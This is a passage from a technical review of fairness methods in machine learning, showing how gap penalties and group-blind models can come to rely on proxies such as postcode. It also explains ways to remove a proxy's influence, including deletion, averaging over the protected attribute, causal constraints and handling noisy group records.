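where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $n_a$ is the number of training examples in group $a$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the network's raw output $f(x)$ into a score between 0 and 1. This version aims at demographic parity. If both averages cover only people with the favourable label, the penalty aims at equal opportunity instead. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists both among the common choices.

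No formula gives the weight $\lambda$ that will produce a particular gap, so the developer trains a model at each of several weights and compares the results. Sometimes none of the models reaches the desired gap. In a comparison by Lohaus and colleagues, the penalty halved the gap in five of eight image-recognition tasks and cut it by 80% in only one. If the weight is too large, the network may give nearly everyone the same answer, which closes the gap but makes it useless as a classifier.

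Constrained training lets the developer specify the permitted gap between groups directly. But a limit on the gap in approval rates is hard to optimise under, so several methods limit the correlation between the protected attribute and the model's output instead. Because this is only an approximation, a model can satisfy the correlation limit while approval rates still differ between groups.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes another method, which works with any type of model that can learn from weighted examples. It converts the constraint into penalties and rewards for approvals. Suppose the two groups are the same size and group 0 has the higher approval rate. If each mistake has a penalty of 1, adding $\lambda$ times the gap in approval rates to the model's error rate is the same as adding a penalty of $2\lambda$ for each approval in group 0 and a reward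 of $2\lambda$ for each approval in group 1. At $\lambda=0.1$, favourable labels in group 1 and unfavourable labels in group 0 count 1.2 times in training, and all other labels count 0.8 times. The developer trains a model on these weights, measures the gap, raises $\lambda$ if the gap is too wide, and trains again. Above $\lambda=0.5$, the reward exceeds the penalty for a mistake, so the procedure treats even unfavourable labels in group 1 as favourable.

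The method comes in two versions. Exponentiated gradient keeps the models from all the rounds and chooses among them at random for each decision. Grid search tries a list of weights and keeps one model, which makes it more practical for large models, as *FIFA* (2022) explains. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, warns that with grid search in the AIF360 toolkit, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance the user enters.

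### Why the model infers the group

A group-blind model, like the feature-based corrections applied after training, can raise group 1's scores only by giving higher scores for inputs that are more common in that group. Even an input that has no bearing on the outcome becomes useful if it indicates the group. Lipton and colleagues add that this gives developers an incentive to collect such inputs.

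The lender, whose model marked down the disfavoured postcode, and the credit union, whose model ignored postcode, show how the penalty's weight affects this reliance. Both models start with a gap of 0.18 between the groups' average scores. Suppose each organisation retrains its linear model to minimise mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared gap. The coefficients on the disfavoured postcode become

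$$\text{lender: } -0.3\cdot\frac{0.69}{\lambda+0.69},\qquad\text{credit union: } 0.15\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+0.47}.$$

| Penalty weight (λ) | Lender: postcode coefficient | Lender: gap in average scores | Credit union: postcode coefficient | Credit union: gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
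| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gap shrinks at almost the same rate at the lender and the credit union, but proxy reliance falls to zero at the lender and rises from zero at the credit union. With a very large weight, both models end up with the same scores that the smallest post-training corrections gave them.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this is a general feature of the best group-blind models. For two groups and under mild assumptions, the most accurate group-blind score that satisfies demographic parity depends on a person's inputs only through the expected label and a measure of how strongly the inputs suggest one group over the other. This measure works the same way as the bias score of Chen and colleagues. Divol and Gaucher also report an earlier proof that, for yes/no decisions,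 the best group-blind rule compares the expected label with a threshold that varies with the person's probability of belonging to each group.

They also prove that the best score does not, in general, rank people by their expected labels. An input unrelated to the outcome can therefore put a stronger candidate below a weaker one from the same group.

### Hair length in a hiring model

Lipton and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. The simulated employer had hired based only on work experience. A candidate with 10.2 years had a 50% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about a 99% chance. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was longer on average for women.

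An ordinary model trained on these records used only experience. A second model, trained with a published method that constrains the correlation between gender and the output, nearly equalized the hiring rates, with women's at about 105% of men's, but it did so by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would almost certainly have hired, because their hair was short, and it hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have earned them the job.

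Like the credit union, the simulated employer had not favored men over women with the same experience in its past decisions. The gap came from differences in experience, and the only other input the model could use to offset it was hair length. Few employers would knowingly include hair length in a hiring model. Lipton and colleagues chose it because it is plainly irrelevant, but a less conspicuous indicator of gender would have worked just as well.

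### Graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues' second experiment used real records from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The inputs included country of origin, research interests and test scores, and the label recorded whether faculty reviewers had judged the applicant good enough. The admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. They trained models on half of the records and tested them on the other half.

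Without a constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The strictest setting of the constraint raised this to only 77.6%. It rejected 43 applicants who would otherwise have been admitted. Five of them were women, all with "male-like" characteristics in their other inputs. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men whose inputs resembled those of women. Because the inputs predicted gender poorly (AUC 0.59), the correction often helped or harmed the wrong people.

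Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that research interest was one of the proxies. The constrained model favoured applicants in subfields that women had more often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized those in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women in the subfields with the fewest women. If applicants learned of the pattern, it could also steer women away from those subfields in future.

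Five women are a small number, and the case against the constraint is less clear here than in the hiring simulation. The unconstrained model would have learned from the altered labels to mark down inputs typical of women, just as the lender's model learned from the prejudiced officers to mark down a postcode. Women with male-typical inputs would have escaped much of that penalty. Some of the five may have been admitted originally for that reason, in which case the constraint removed an unfair advantage over other women. Comparing both models with one trained on the original labels would show how many of the five this explains.

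### Image networks that separate the groups

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether neural networks also infer the group when a gap penalty pushes them towards demographic parity. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes/no labels for attributes such as smiling, young and male. They formed 72 pairs from nine of these attributes, each with one attribute to predict and another to treat as protected. For each pair, they trained networks at twelve penalty strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the output of its last internal layer to predict the protected attribute.

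In 71 of the 72 pairs, the protected attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty grew stronger, significantly so in 62. The trend in the remaining pair was not significant. When the networks predicted whether a person was "attractive" and gender was the protected attribute, the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. The researchers excluded networks that gave almost everyone the same answer. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the penalty with massaging, Kamiran and Calders' method of changing training labels.

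A network can contain information about gender without using it, so these results do not yet establish reliance. To investigate that, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or "heads", on top of the same internal layers. One head, $f$, predicts the target and the other, $g$, predicts the protected attribute. After training, they add the two together:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2.$$

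The coefficient $a_1$ sets how much the score changes with the person's apparent group, and the constant $a_2$ shifts everyone's score equally. Both heads are linear functions of the last layer, so their sum is too, and the developer can merge them into a single head. The resulting network has the same structure as an ordinary one but explicitly adjusts its scores by inferred group. The researchers could compare its behaviour with that of the penalized networks.

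With suitable values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, the combined heads reproduced the decisions of a penalized network about as well as a second penalized network did when trained from a different random starting point. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of $g$ from a penalized network's score approximately recovered the decisions of a network trained without the penalty. So for these tasks, the penalty had roughly the same effect as using a different threshold for each apparent gender.

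The researchers then replaced each person's value of $g$ with the typical value for the other group. For the "attractive" task, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from a new starting point. For the "smiling" task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from about 15 to 10 percentage points, they could not clearly distinguish the effect from variation between training runs.

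The swap was made in the two-headed reconstruction because nobody can directly change the apparent gender inside the penalized network. It is therefore evidence of how such networks treat people overall, but it cannot prove that a particular person lost out because of gender. Gender can also be inferred far more reliably from photographs than from the admissions records. A network that recognises gender with 98% accuracy will misdirect few of its adjustments, far fewer than a lender that infers race from postcodes.

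### Group distinctions as a remedy

A defender of gap penalties can accept these findings and still argue that some distinction by group is justified. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that whether a disparity calls for a remedy depends on its cause. In American higher education, the gap between white and Black students stems from well-documented discrimination. The gap between white and Asian students favours Asian students, despite discrimination against them. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but a policy that treats them alike ignores that history. Fazelpour and Lipton also warn that insisting on race-blind policies can block efforts to repair the effects of past racism.

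This reply is persuasive in the lender's case, because the correction undoes the effect of the officers' prejudice. It could also apply to the credit union. If discrimination by employers explains why fewer people in group 1 have a steady income, the credit union might reasonably decide to lend to more people in that group.

But a group-blind model delivers that remedy unevenly. Under a strong penalty, the credit union approves 640 of the 800 people in group 1 who lack a steady income. The other 160 are still refused because they live in the favoured postcode. In group 0, 40 people without a steady income get loans because they live in the disfavoured postcode. An argument for helping group 1 does not justify using postcode to choose which of its members get help.

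Lipton and colleagues prefer openly setting a threshold for each group for this reason. An organisation can select the highest-rated people in each group and set the thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision. Policymakers can also debate a threshold more easily than a penalty weight. Their argument assumes that the law permits such thresholds and that the ratings within each group are sound. The second assumption is false for the lender, whose scores already penalise a postcode.

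### How far the finding extends

Lohaus and colleagues limit their claim to some methods on some datasets. They tested penalties on outcome gaps and massaging of the training labels. They do not expect the same result from methods that train a network to remove group information from its internal layers, but they did not run their two-headed analysis on those methods.

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even some methods without that explicit aim may not increase the group information in a network's internal features. The researchers trained networks to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs, using training data in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. Fair mixup, which trains a network on blends of examples, reduced the equalized-odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The accuracy of recovering gender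 from the network's internal features fell from 83.4% to 82.9%, and it also fell slightly on two other face datasets.

These results are compatible with those of Lohaus and colleagues, because the training method and the fairness criterion both differed. But they show that the gap can shrink without the protected attribute becoming easier to recover. Another of their experiments fits the two-headed account well. An attacker could guess gender with 56.5% accuracy from the original network's scores alone, no better than chance from the corrected network's scores alone, and with 75.2% accuracy from both. If a correction shifts scores according to apparent gender, comparing the scores before and after it would reveal gender.

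Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, examined what a small gap can conceal. They trained 960 models to detect skin cancer or glaucoma from medical images, most of them with fairness penalties. In these networks, the score is a constant plus a sum of contributions from internal features, so the gap in average scores is the sum of the gaps in those contributions. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. Their "cancellation ratio" measures how much of the difference disappears in this way:

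$$C=1-\frac{|\text{gap in average scores}|}{\text{sum of the absolute gaps in contributions}}.$$

They compute the gaps separately for people with each label, in line with equalized odds. The credit union example is a simple version for demographic parity. Before the penalty, only income contributed to the gap, so $C$ was 0. Under a very strong penalty, income raises group 0's average score relative to group 1's by 0.09 and postcode lowers it by the same amount, so $C$ is 1. In the medical models with penalties on outcomes alone, $C$ ranged from 0.63 to 0.83.

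When Özbulak and colleagues also penalized the gaps in the contributions of individual features, those gaps fell by 42% to 82%. The equalized-odds gap fell by a further 9% to 39%, while balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The features are internal to the network, so the results don't show which visible characteristics acted as proxies. The ratios also don't show that the outcome penalties caused the cancellation, since that would require the same figures for models trained without a penalty.

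In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compared models before and after correction by exponentiated gradient, with equalized odds as the constraint. They used data on urinary infections in children, bleeding in heart patients and reoffending. For each model, they ranked the inputs by average influence on predictions before and after correction, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The ranking for logistic regression barely changed, with agreement of 0.95 or 0.96 on every dataset. For neural networks, agreement was 0.91 on the bleeding data but only 0.67 on reoffending and 0.61 on infections.

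The infection result needs caution because the corrected network detected only about 1% of infections, down from 53%, and a network that has nearly stopped predicting infections depends little on any input. The change in the reoffending network's ranking is more informative because that network remained usable, although its accuracy fell from 74% to 65%. But a different ranking shows only that the model relies on its inputs differently, not whether the correction reduced or increased its reliance on a proxy.

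### Measuring reliance before and after training

A developer can check whether the penalty makes the model rely more on a proxy by training the model with and without it, then testing both versions on pairs of applications that differ only in the proxy. At the credit union, changing the postcode affects no decisions without the penalty, but with it, the change reverses the decision for all 1,000 applicants without a steady income. A developer who checked only the gap in approval rates, which has closed completely, would miss this warning sign.

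The direction of a feature's effect matters as well as its size. If a postcode lowered scores by 0.1 before training with the penalty and raises them by 0.1 afterwards, the average size of its effect is the same, but people with that postcode now have an advantage instead of a disadvantage. The developer should also repeat the comparison over several training runs, because retraining alone changed about 7% of decisions in the "attractive" task.

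With photographs or other inputs that contain no named proxy, the developer can check whether the protected attribute has become easier to recover from the last layer, or whether changes in people's scores correlate with their predicted group. Either result justifies a closer look, but neither is enough to reject the correction. The lender's scores also change with postcode, for example, because the correction removes an unjustified penalty. Individual cases can help to distinguish a justified change from a harmful one, starting with members of the disadvantaged group whom the model approved before the correction and refuses after it.

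## Removing a named proxy's influence from the model

A gap penalty can increase or decrease a model's reliance on postcode, but only as a by-product of closing the gap. A developer who already knows that postcode is a proxy can target it directly. The simplest method, deletion, requires only the ability to retrain the model. The other methods also require records of the protected attribute, A, for at least some people, and some require a causal graph or the model's code.

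### Deleting the proxy

In the lending example, deleting the postcode removes its influence. The only remaining input is income, which is unrelated to the group. Retraining gives a score of $0.35+0.3M$, and the lender approves exactly the applicants with a steady income. More generally, under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, leaving out a proxy is enough if it has no effect on the model's other inputs.

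The condition fails if the records include something that follows from where people live. Suppose the lender also knows which of two bank branches each applicant uses, and 90% of people use the one in their own postcode, whatever their group or income. A model that has the postcode gives the branch no weight, because the branch adds nothing to what the postcode reveals about the group. If the lender deletes the postcode and retrains, the score becomes

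$$R=0.47+0.3M-0.24B,$$

where $B=1$ means the branch in the disfavoured postcode. Four fifths of the postcode penalty has moved to the branch. The lender now refuses steady earners who use that branch, and its approval rates are 37% in group 0 and 13% in group 1, compared with 40% and 10% before the deletion.

Deleting a proxy can widen the gap between groups. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) simulated a task with two binary proxies, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The label was nearly always favourable when $X_1$ and $X_2$ matched and nearly always unfavourable when they differed. A third input had a small effect and the same distribution in both groups. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 50,000 cases, then deleted $X_1$ and fitted it again. Their measure of discrimination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' predicted outcomes, rose from 14.0%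 to 24.8%. This divergence is a statistical distance that does not translate directly into percentage points.

The set-up explains the increase. $X_1$ and $X_2$ match for 75% of one group and 80% of the other, so a model that uses both inputs gives the groups similar predictions. But $X_2$ alone differs greatly between the groups, with one of its values occurring in 15% of the first group and 75% of the second. If the groups are the same size, their average predictions are about 75% and 80% with both inputs, and 65% and 89% with $X_2$ alone. The published probabilities imply a starting divergence far below 14.0%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Deleting $X_1$ ended the model's reliance on it, but also removed the information needed to tell which values of $X_2$ were favourable.

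Wang and colleagues used a different method to bring the divergence to zero. They kept the finished model and altered the inputs of people in the disadvantaged group, partly at random, before the model received them. This method requires knowing each person's group at decision time and targets the gap between groups, so it does not replace removing a proxy. A developer who deletes a proxy should check how well the remaining inputs predict it, and then test how much the retrained model relies on those inputs.

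### Adjusting the proxy instead of deleting it

Deletion also discards whatever legitimate information the proxy contained. Sharma gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the value, so that the longest histories all look the same, and keep the rest. Sharma's "feature adjuster" is a learned version of this idea. It takes a person's other inputs, $X_o$, and computes an amount to add to the proxy:

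$$P_{\text{adj}}=P+g(X_o).$$

Training chooses the function $g$ that minimises

$$D\big(P+g(X_o),\,A\big)+\lambda\,\|g(X_o)\|.$$

The term $D$ measures how strongly the adjusted feature reveals the group. For $D$, Sharma uses the statistic from the proxy test described earlier, the highest share of group members in any region of the feature's values. The other term keeps the corrections small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the highest share jumps whenever someone crosses from one region to another, Sharma trains on a smooth approximation in which each person counts partly towards several neighbouring regions. The developer needs A only to train the adjuster. The lending model then trains on the adjusted feature and the other inputs, without the original proxy.

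In Sharma's simulations with a group that made up 20% of the population, the adjuster lowered the highest share by 35% to 72%. Every feature that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. Flagged features that predicted the outcome strongly kept 68% to 88% of their contribution to the downstream model's AUC when the adjuster was a neural network, and 79% to 90% when it used boosted trees. For weak predictors, the range was 39% to 137%, because their original contribution was too small to measure reliably.

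Sharma then used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The lowest education levels indicated that a person belonged to the census category "some other race", which made up about 12% of the data. Random noise served as a comparison.

| Version of the education feature | Highest share of group members | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
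| Moderate random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Strong random noise added | 19.5% | −0.0003 |
| Neural adjuster, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Neural adjuster, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Neural adjuster, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjuster is clearly better than noise. With $\lambda=0.05$, the education feature reveals little more about the group than the population share does, but keeps about three quarters of its predictive value.

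These results concern what the feature reveals by itself, but the downstream model also receives $X_o$. Since $g$ is a fixed function of $X_o$, a sufficiently flexible model can learn to subtract $g(X_o)$ and recover the original proxy exactly. Given income and an adjusted postcode $P+g(M)$, the invented lender's model could reproduce its old scores for every applicant. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses single features and that several features together can still reveal the group. To find out whether the adjustment has reduced proxy reliance, a developer has to change the original postcode, rerun the adjuster and compare the final decisions.

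### Fitting with the group, then averaging it out

The invented lender's model relies on postcode because the lender deleted A, which left the officers' prejudice to be absorbed by the best available stand-in. Another method therefore gives the model the protected attribute during fitting and removes it afterwards. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, set it out in three steps:

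1. Fit a model $\mu(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome from all the inputs and the protected attribute.
2. Choose a weight $P^*(a)$ for each group, usually its share of the population. The weights are the same for everyone.
3. For each applicant, compute the prediction as if they belonged to each group in turn, and take the weighted average:

$$h(x)=\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P^*(a).$$

According to Lindholm and colleagues, the economists Pope and Sydnor published essentially the same procedure in 2011. Lindholm and colleagues add a probabilistic justification and a way to correct the resulting totals. Because the weights are fixed, the score no longer depends on guessing the applicant's group.

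In the lending example, the model fitted with A is the loan officers' own rule, $0.6+0.3M-0.5A$, with no weight on the postcode. Half of the applicants belong to each group, so averaging gives

$$h=0.6+0.3M-0.5\times 0.5=0.35+0.3M.$$

| Steady income (M) | Postcode (P) | Applicants, group 0 / group 1 | Group-blind score and decision | Averaged score and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 / 100 | 0.8, approve | 0.65, approve |
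| 1 | 1 | 100 / 400 | 0.5, refuse | 0.65, approve |
| 0 | 0 | 400 / 100 | 0.5, refuse | 0.35, refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 100 / 400 | 0.2, refuse | 0.35, refuse |

With the threshold still at 0.6, the lender approves 500 people in each group. The steady earners in the disfavoured postcode gain loans, 100 from group 0 and 400 from group 1, and nobody loses one. Approval rates are now equal, although the true positive rates are not. Deletion gave the same result in the two-input version, but here the result also holds when the lender knows which branch people use. The branch has no effect on the officers' decisions once A is in the model, so it drops out of the model along with the postcode.

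The averaging step can run after the model is finished, as post-processing does, but it needs each applicant's features and a model fitted with A. The lender can't use it on an existing group-blind model, which doesn't include A, or on a vendor's scores from such a model. If group membership shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount, averaging is equivalent to moving each group's scores up or down, which group thresholds can also do. If the effect of group membership varies with the other features, the lender needs those features to calculate the average.

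The lender's decisions also depend on the weights. If $w$ is the weight on group 1, a steady earner scores $0.9-0.5w$, so the lender approves steady earners only when $w$ is below 0.6. At $w=1$, it would treat everyone as the officers treated group 1 and approve nobody. Averaging spreads the penalty from the officers' prejudice evenly over all applicants instead of removing it. When $w=0.5$, the penalty is 0.25 each.

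### A proxy that also predicts the outcome

Some inputs indicate a person's group but also help predict the outcome in their own right. Diabetes, an example from Lindholm and colleagues, raises health costs and is more common in some ethnic groups. Deleting it would make prices less accurate, but keeping it in a group-blind model lets it act as a proxy for ethnicity. Averaging keeps the effect of diabetes within each group and removes the part that comes from inferring ethnicity from diabetes.

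They illustrate the calculation with invented data on smoking, in which women make more claims than men and 85% of the smokers are women.

| Claims per policyholder | Women | Men | Gender left out | Gender averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Leaving gender out makes smoking look more expensive than it is, because the smokers' rate mostly reflects the rate for women. Averaging over gender uses the share of women among all policyholders, 44.8%, for both smokers and non-smokers, which shrinks the difference between the two groups from 0.053 to 0.016.

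The correction can also raise prices. In a simulated health portfolio where most smokers were men, who claimed less than women, the group-blind price understated the cost of smoking, and averaging increased the amount charged for it. In the version where 80% of smokers were women, a neural network trained without gender charged smokers more than non-smokers for childbirth-related costs, although smoking did not affect those costs in the simulation.

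The same thing happens to the lender if income differs between groups. Suppose 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have a steady income, the officers follow the same prejudiced rule as before, and the lender has deleted both A and the postcode. Because income now indicates the group, the model learns $0.2+0.6M$, which gives income twice the weight it had in the officers' rule. Averaging gives $0.35+0.3M$, which restores the original weight. Both scores lead to the same decisions at a threshold of 0.6, but if the lender sets interest rates by score, people without a steady income pay higher rates under the learned score than under the averaged one.

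Averaging leaves in place any effect an input has within a group, including any penalty that officers applied to the postcode itself. The developer must decide separately whether that effect is acceptable. Lindholm and colleagues also suggest rescaling inputs where needed to make them comparable between groups before fitting the model. Waist-to-hip ratios, for example, differ between men and women, so the same ratio can mean a different health risk for each.

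For insurers, the averaged prices may also not add up to the expected claims. In the smoking example, they cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. An insurer can correct the total by scaling all prices in proportion, changing the weights, or adding or subtracting the same amount from every price, though subtracting could make some prices negative. In this example, raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the shortfall exactly. The lender doesn't have this problem because the officers' penalty was the same at every income.

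### Combinations missing from the data

Computing $\mu(x,a)$ for both groups requires training data that include people from both groups with similar inputs. Lindholm and colleagues describe an education field with the value "girls college degree". No man has that value, so the data provide no basis for predicting the outcome for such a man. If this is the field's only single-sex value, the insurer can put all the weight on women. If the field also includes "boys college degree", no choice of weights works. The insurer must then drop the field or assume that gender has the same effect at every college, which the data cannot confirm.

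Software will usually return a prediction for the missing combination anyway. Suppose everyone in group 1 lives in the disfavoured postcode and nobody in group 0 does. The model cannot tell the effect of the group from the effect of the postcode, and these two formulas fit the lender's records equally well:

$$0.6+0.3M-0.5A\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6+0.3M-0.25A-0.25P.$$

Averaging the left-hand formula gives $0.35+0.3M$, and averaging the right-hand one gives $0.475+0.3M-0.25P$. With the second result, the lender still refuses steady earners in the disfavoured postcode. Many training procedures tend to spread weight over inputs that carry the same information, so the lender could easily get the right-hand formula. Group thresholds remove the postcode's effect for every real applicant in this situation, as shown earlier. Averaging works best when enough people live outside their group's typical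 postcode.

Lindholm and colleagues repeated their simulation with a simple regression that could not represent childbirth costs properly. The averaged prices were inaccurate, but they still did not rely on smoking as a proxy for gender.

### Cancelling a proxy's effects on other inputs

A proxy can also act through other inputs that remain in the model, so removing its total effect may require keeping the proxy as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues show this with a linear model in which the protected attribute influences the proxy, $P=\alpha_P A+N_P$, and both influence another feature, $X=\beta P+\alpha_X A+N_X$. The score is a weighted sum of the feature and the proxy, $R=\lambda_X X+\lambda_P P$.

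Here $N_P$ and $N_X$ are independent noise, the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ coefficients describe the world, and the developer chooses $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_X$. To find the proxy's total effect, set it to a fixed value $p$ for everyone and substitute the equation for $X$ into the score:

$$R=\lambda_P\,p+\lambda_X(\alpha_X A+\beta p+N_X)=(\lambda_P+\beta\lambda_X)\,p+\lambda_X(\alpha_X A+N_X).$$

The score has the same distribution at every value of $p$ only if the coefficient on $p$ is zero, so

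$$\lambda_P=-\beta\lambda_X.$$

Substituting this back gives $R=\lambda_X(X-\beta P)$. In practice, the developer subtracts from $X$ the part that the proxy caused and trains on what is left.

Suppose $X$ is the income an applicant has left each month after commuting, in hundreds of dollars. Living in the disfavoured postcode adds $200 a month to commuting costs, so $\beta=-2$, and the model gives $X$ a weight of 0.05. If the lender only deletes the postcode from the model, living there still lowers an applicant's score by 0.10 through commuting costs. The constraint sets $\lambda_P=0.10$, which adds that amount back to the scores of residents of the disfavoured postcode.

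Whether this is an improvement depends on what the lender regards as legitimate. If the lender accepts commuting costs as a fair reason for a lower score, two applicants with the same income after commuting should get the same score. The corrected model would give them scores 0.10 apart if their postcodes differed, so it relies on the postcode when the legitimate inputs stay fixed. The constraint suits a lender that regards the longer commute as part of the disadvantage it wants to remove. The constraint leaves the term $\lambda_X\alpha_X A$ unchanged, so any influence of the group on income that does not pass through the postcode remains.

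For nonlinear models, Kilbertus and colleagues require that the developer can write the prediction as a function with the proxy and the other underlying causes as separate inputs, and that some setting of the model's parameters leaves the prediction unchanged when only the proxy varies. The developer can then search among such settings for the most accurate one.

The method is only as good as the causal graph. Since the group influences both postcode and income, a regression of $X$ on the postcode alone does not recover $\beta$. By the standard formula for omitted variables, it gives

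$$\beta+\alpha_X\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}.$$

If members of group 1 have $100 a month less for reasons unrelated to where they live, and the postcodes are distributed as in the lending example, the estimate is −2.6 instead of −2. The lender would then set $\lambda_P$ to 0.13 and give the disfavoured postcode an unearned advantage of 0.03. Including A in the regression fixes this error, but the lender cannot include a common cause it has not recorded.

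An arrow in the causal graph may also point the wrong way. If people with less money move to the disfavoured postcode because it is cheap, the postcode has no effect on $X$, and deleting the postcode would have been enough. Applying the constraint would then introduce a reward for living there. Past records can look the same whichever direction is correct.

Averaging depends less on the causal graph. Lindholm and colleagues prove that the average weighted by population shares equals the expected outcome after setting the inputs to $x$, provided that the group influences the inputs and the outcome and no unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. If the assumption is wrong, the price loses this causal meaning, but its weights still do not depend on the applicant's inputs. Lindholm and colleagues chose not to estimate a full causal graph, partly because motor insurers typically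 use more than 50 inputs.

### Replacing part of a finished program

A developer with access to the model's code can change only the calculation that uses the proxy. Datta and colleagues, who define proxy use by the intermediate results in a program, pair their detection method with such a repair. The detection step lists every intermediate result whose association with the protected attribute and influence on the model's output both exceed set limits. A person decides which of these uses are unacceptable. For each one, the repair tries replacing the intermediate result, or a smaller part of it, with a constant chosen to preserve as much accuracy as possible. It keeps the most accurate version that no longer exceeds the limits.

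Searching the smaller parts matters because a program can mix legitimate and illegitimate information in one step. Suppose the lender's program computes the same model as before in two steps, first $U=M-P$ and then $R=0.5+0.3U$. Replacing $U$ with a constant would give every applicant the same score, but replacing only the $P$ inside it with its average, 0.5, gives $0.5+0.3(M-0.5)=0.35+0.3M$, the same proxy-free score that averaging gives.

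Unlike deletion, the repair does not retrain the model, so no other input can take over the proxy's role. If the lender's program received both postcode and branch, it would give the branch no weight, and the repair would not change that. A model that already splits the penalty between postcode and branch would need repairs to both.

The auditor's limits determine how much reliance survives. With the minimum association of 0.2 considered earlier, the repair would leave the lender's program unchanged.

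### Incomplete and noisy group records

All of these methods except deletion require data on the protected attribute, which many organisations do not have. Lindholm and colleagues note that customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and may not answer them truthfully. If few customers answer, training only on those who do discards most of the records.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, train a neural network that can also use records with missing group membership. For each person, the network predicts the outcome under each possible group, $\mu(x,a)$, and the probability of belonging to that group, $p_a(x)$. Averaging the outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, gives a group-blind prediction.

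Training compares the combined prediction with the actual outcome for everyone, including people whose group is unknown. When a person's group is known, training also compares the prediction for that group with the outcome, and the predicted group probabilities with the actual group. After training, the insurer discards the probabilities and averages $\mu(x,a)$ with fixed weights, as before.

On a simulated portfolio of 100,000 health policies with complete records, this network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, with an average divergence from the true model of 0.00028 compared with 0.00022. When group records were missing, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records, whether or not the gaps were random, and its advantage was larger when more records were missing. The records with known groups must still contain enough evidence to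 separate the effect of the group from the effect of the postcode, so a handful from one neighbourhood would not be enough.

Other organisations hold a group label for everyone, but some labels are deliberately wrong. A privacy technique called randomized response replaces some people's true group with another at random, so no single record can be trusted. Averaging fails if the organisation ignores these errors. If one in five of the invented lender's group records were wrong at random, the model would attribute part of the group's effect to the postcode, and averaging would produce roughly $0.46+0.3M-0.22P$. Almost three quarters of the original postcode penalty would remain, and the lender would still refuse steady earners in the disfavoured postcode.

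Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, correct for this by reweighting the records. In their arrangement, a trusted third party holds the noisy group labels. The insurer sends it the outcomes and the other inputs, which it can first transform, and receives the averaged prices in return. The third party fits one model per group. If each label is correct with probability $\pi$ and there are two groups, a record counts

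$$\frac{\pi}{2\pi-1}\ \text{times towards the recorded group's model and}\ -\frac{1-\pi}{2\pi-1}\ \text{times towards the other.}$$

At $\pi=0.8$, these weights are 4/3 and −1/3. On average, a person whose true group is 1 therefore counts once towards group 1's model (0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1) and not at all towards group 0's (0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0). With enough data, the lender would recover the officers' rule and, after averaging, $0.35+0.3M$.

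This privacy requires more data. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that grows in proportion to $1/(2\pi-1)$. Offsetting that growth takes about 2.8 times as many records at $\pi=0.8$ and 25 times as many at $\pi=0.6$. Errors in the protected attribute must also be unrelated to the inputs and the outcome. Randomized response guarantees this, but estimating race from addresses does not.

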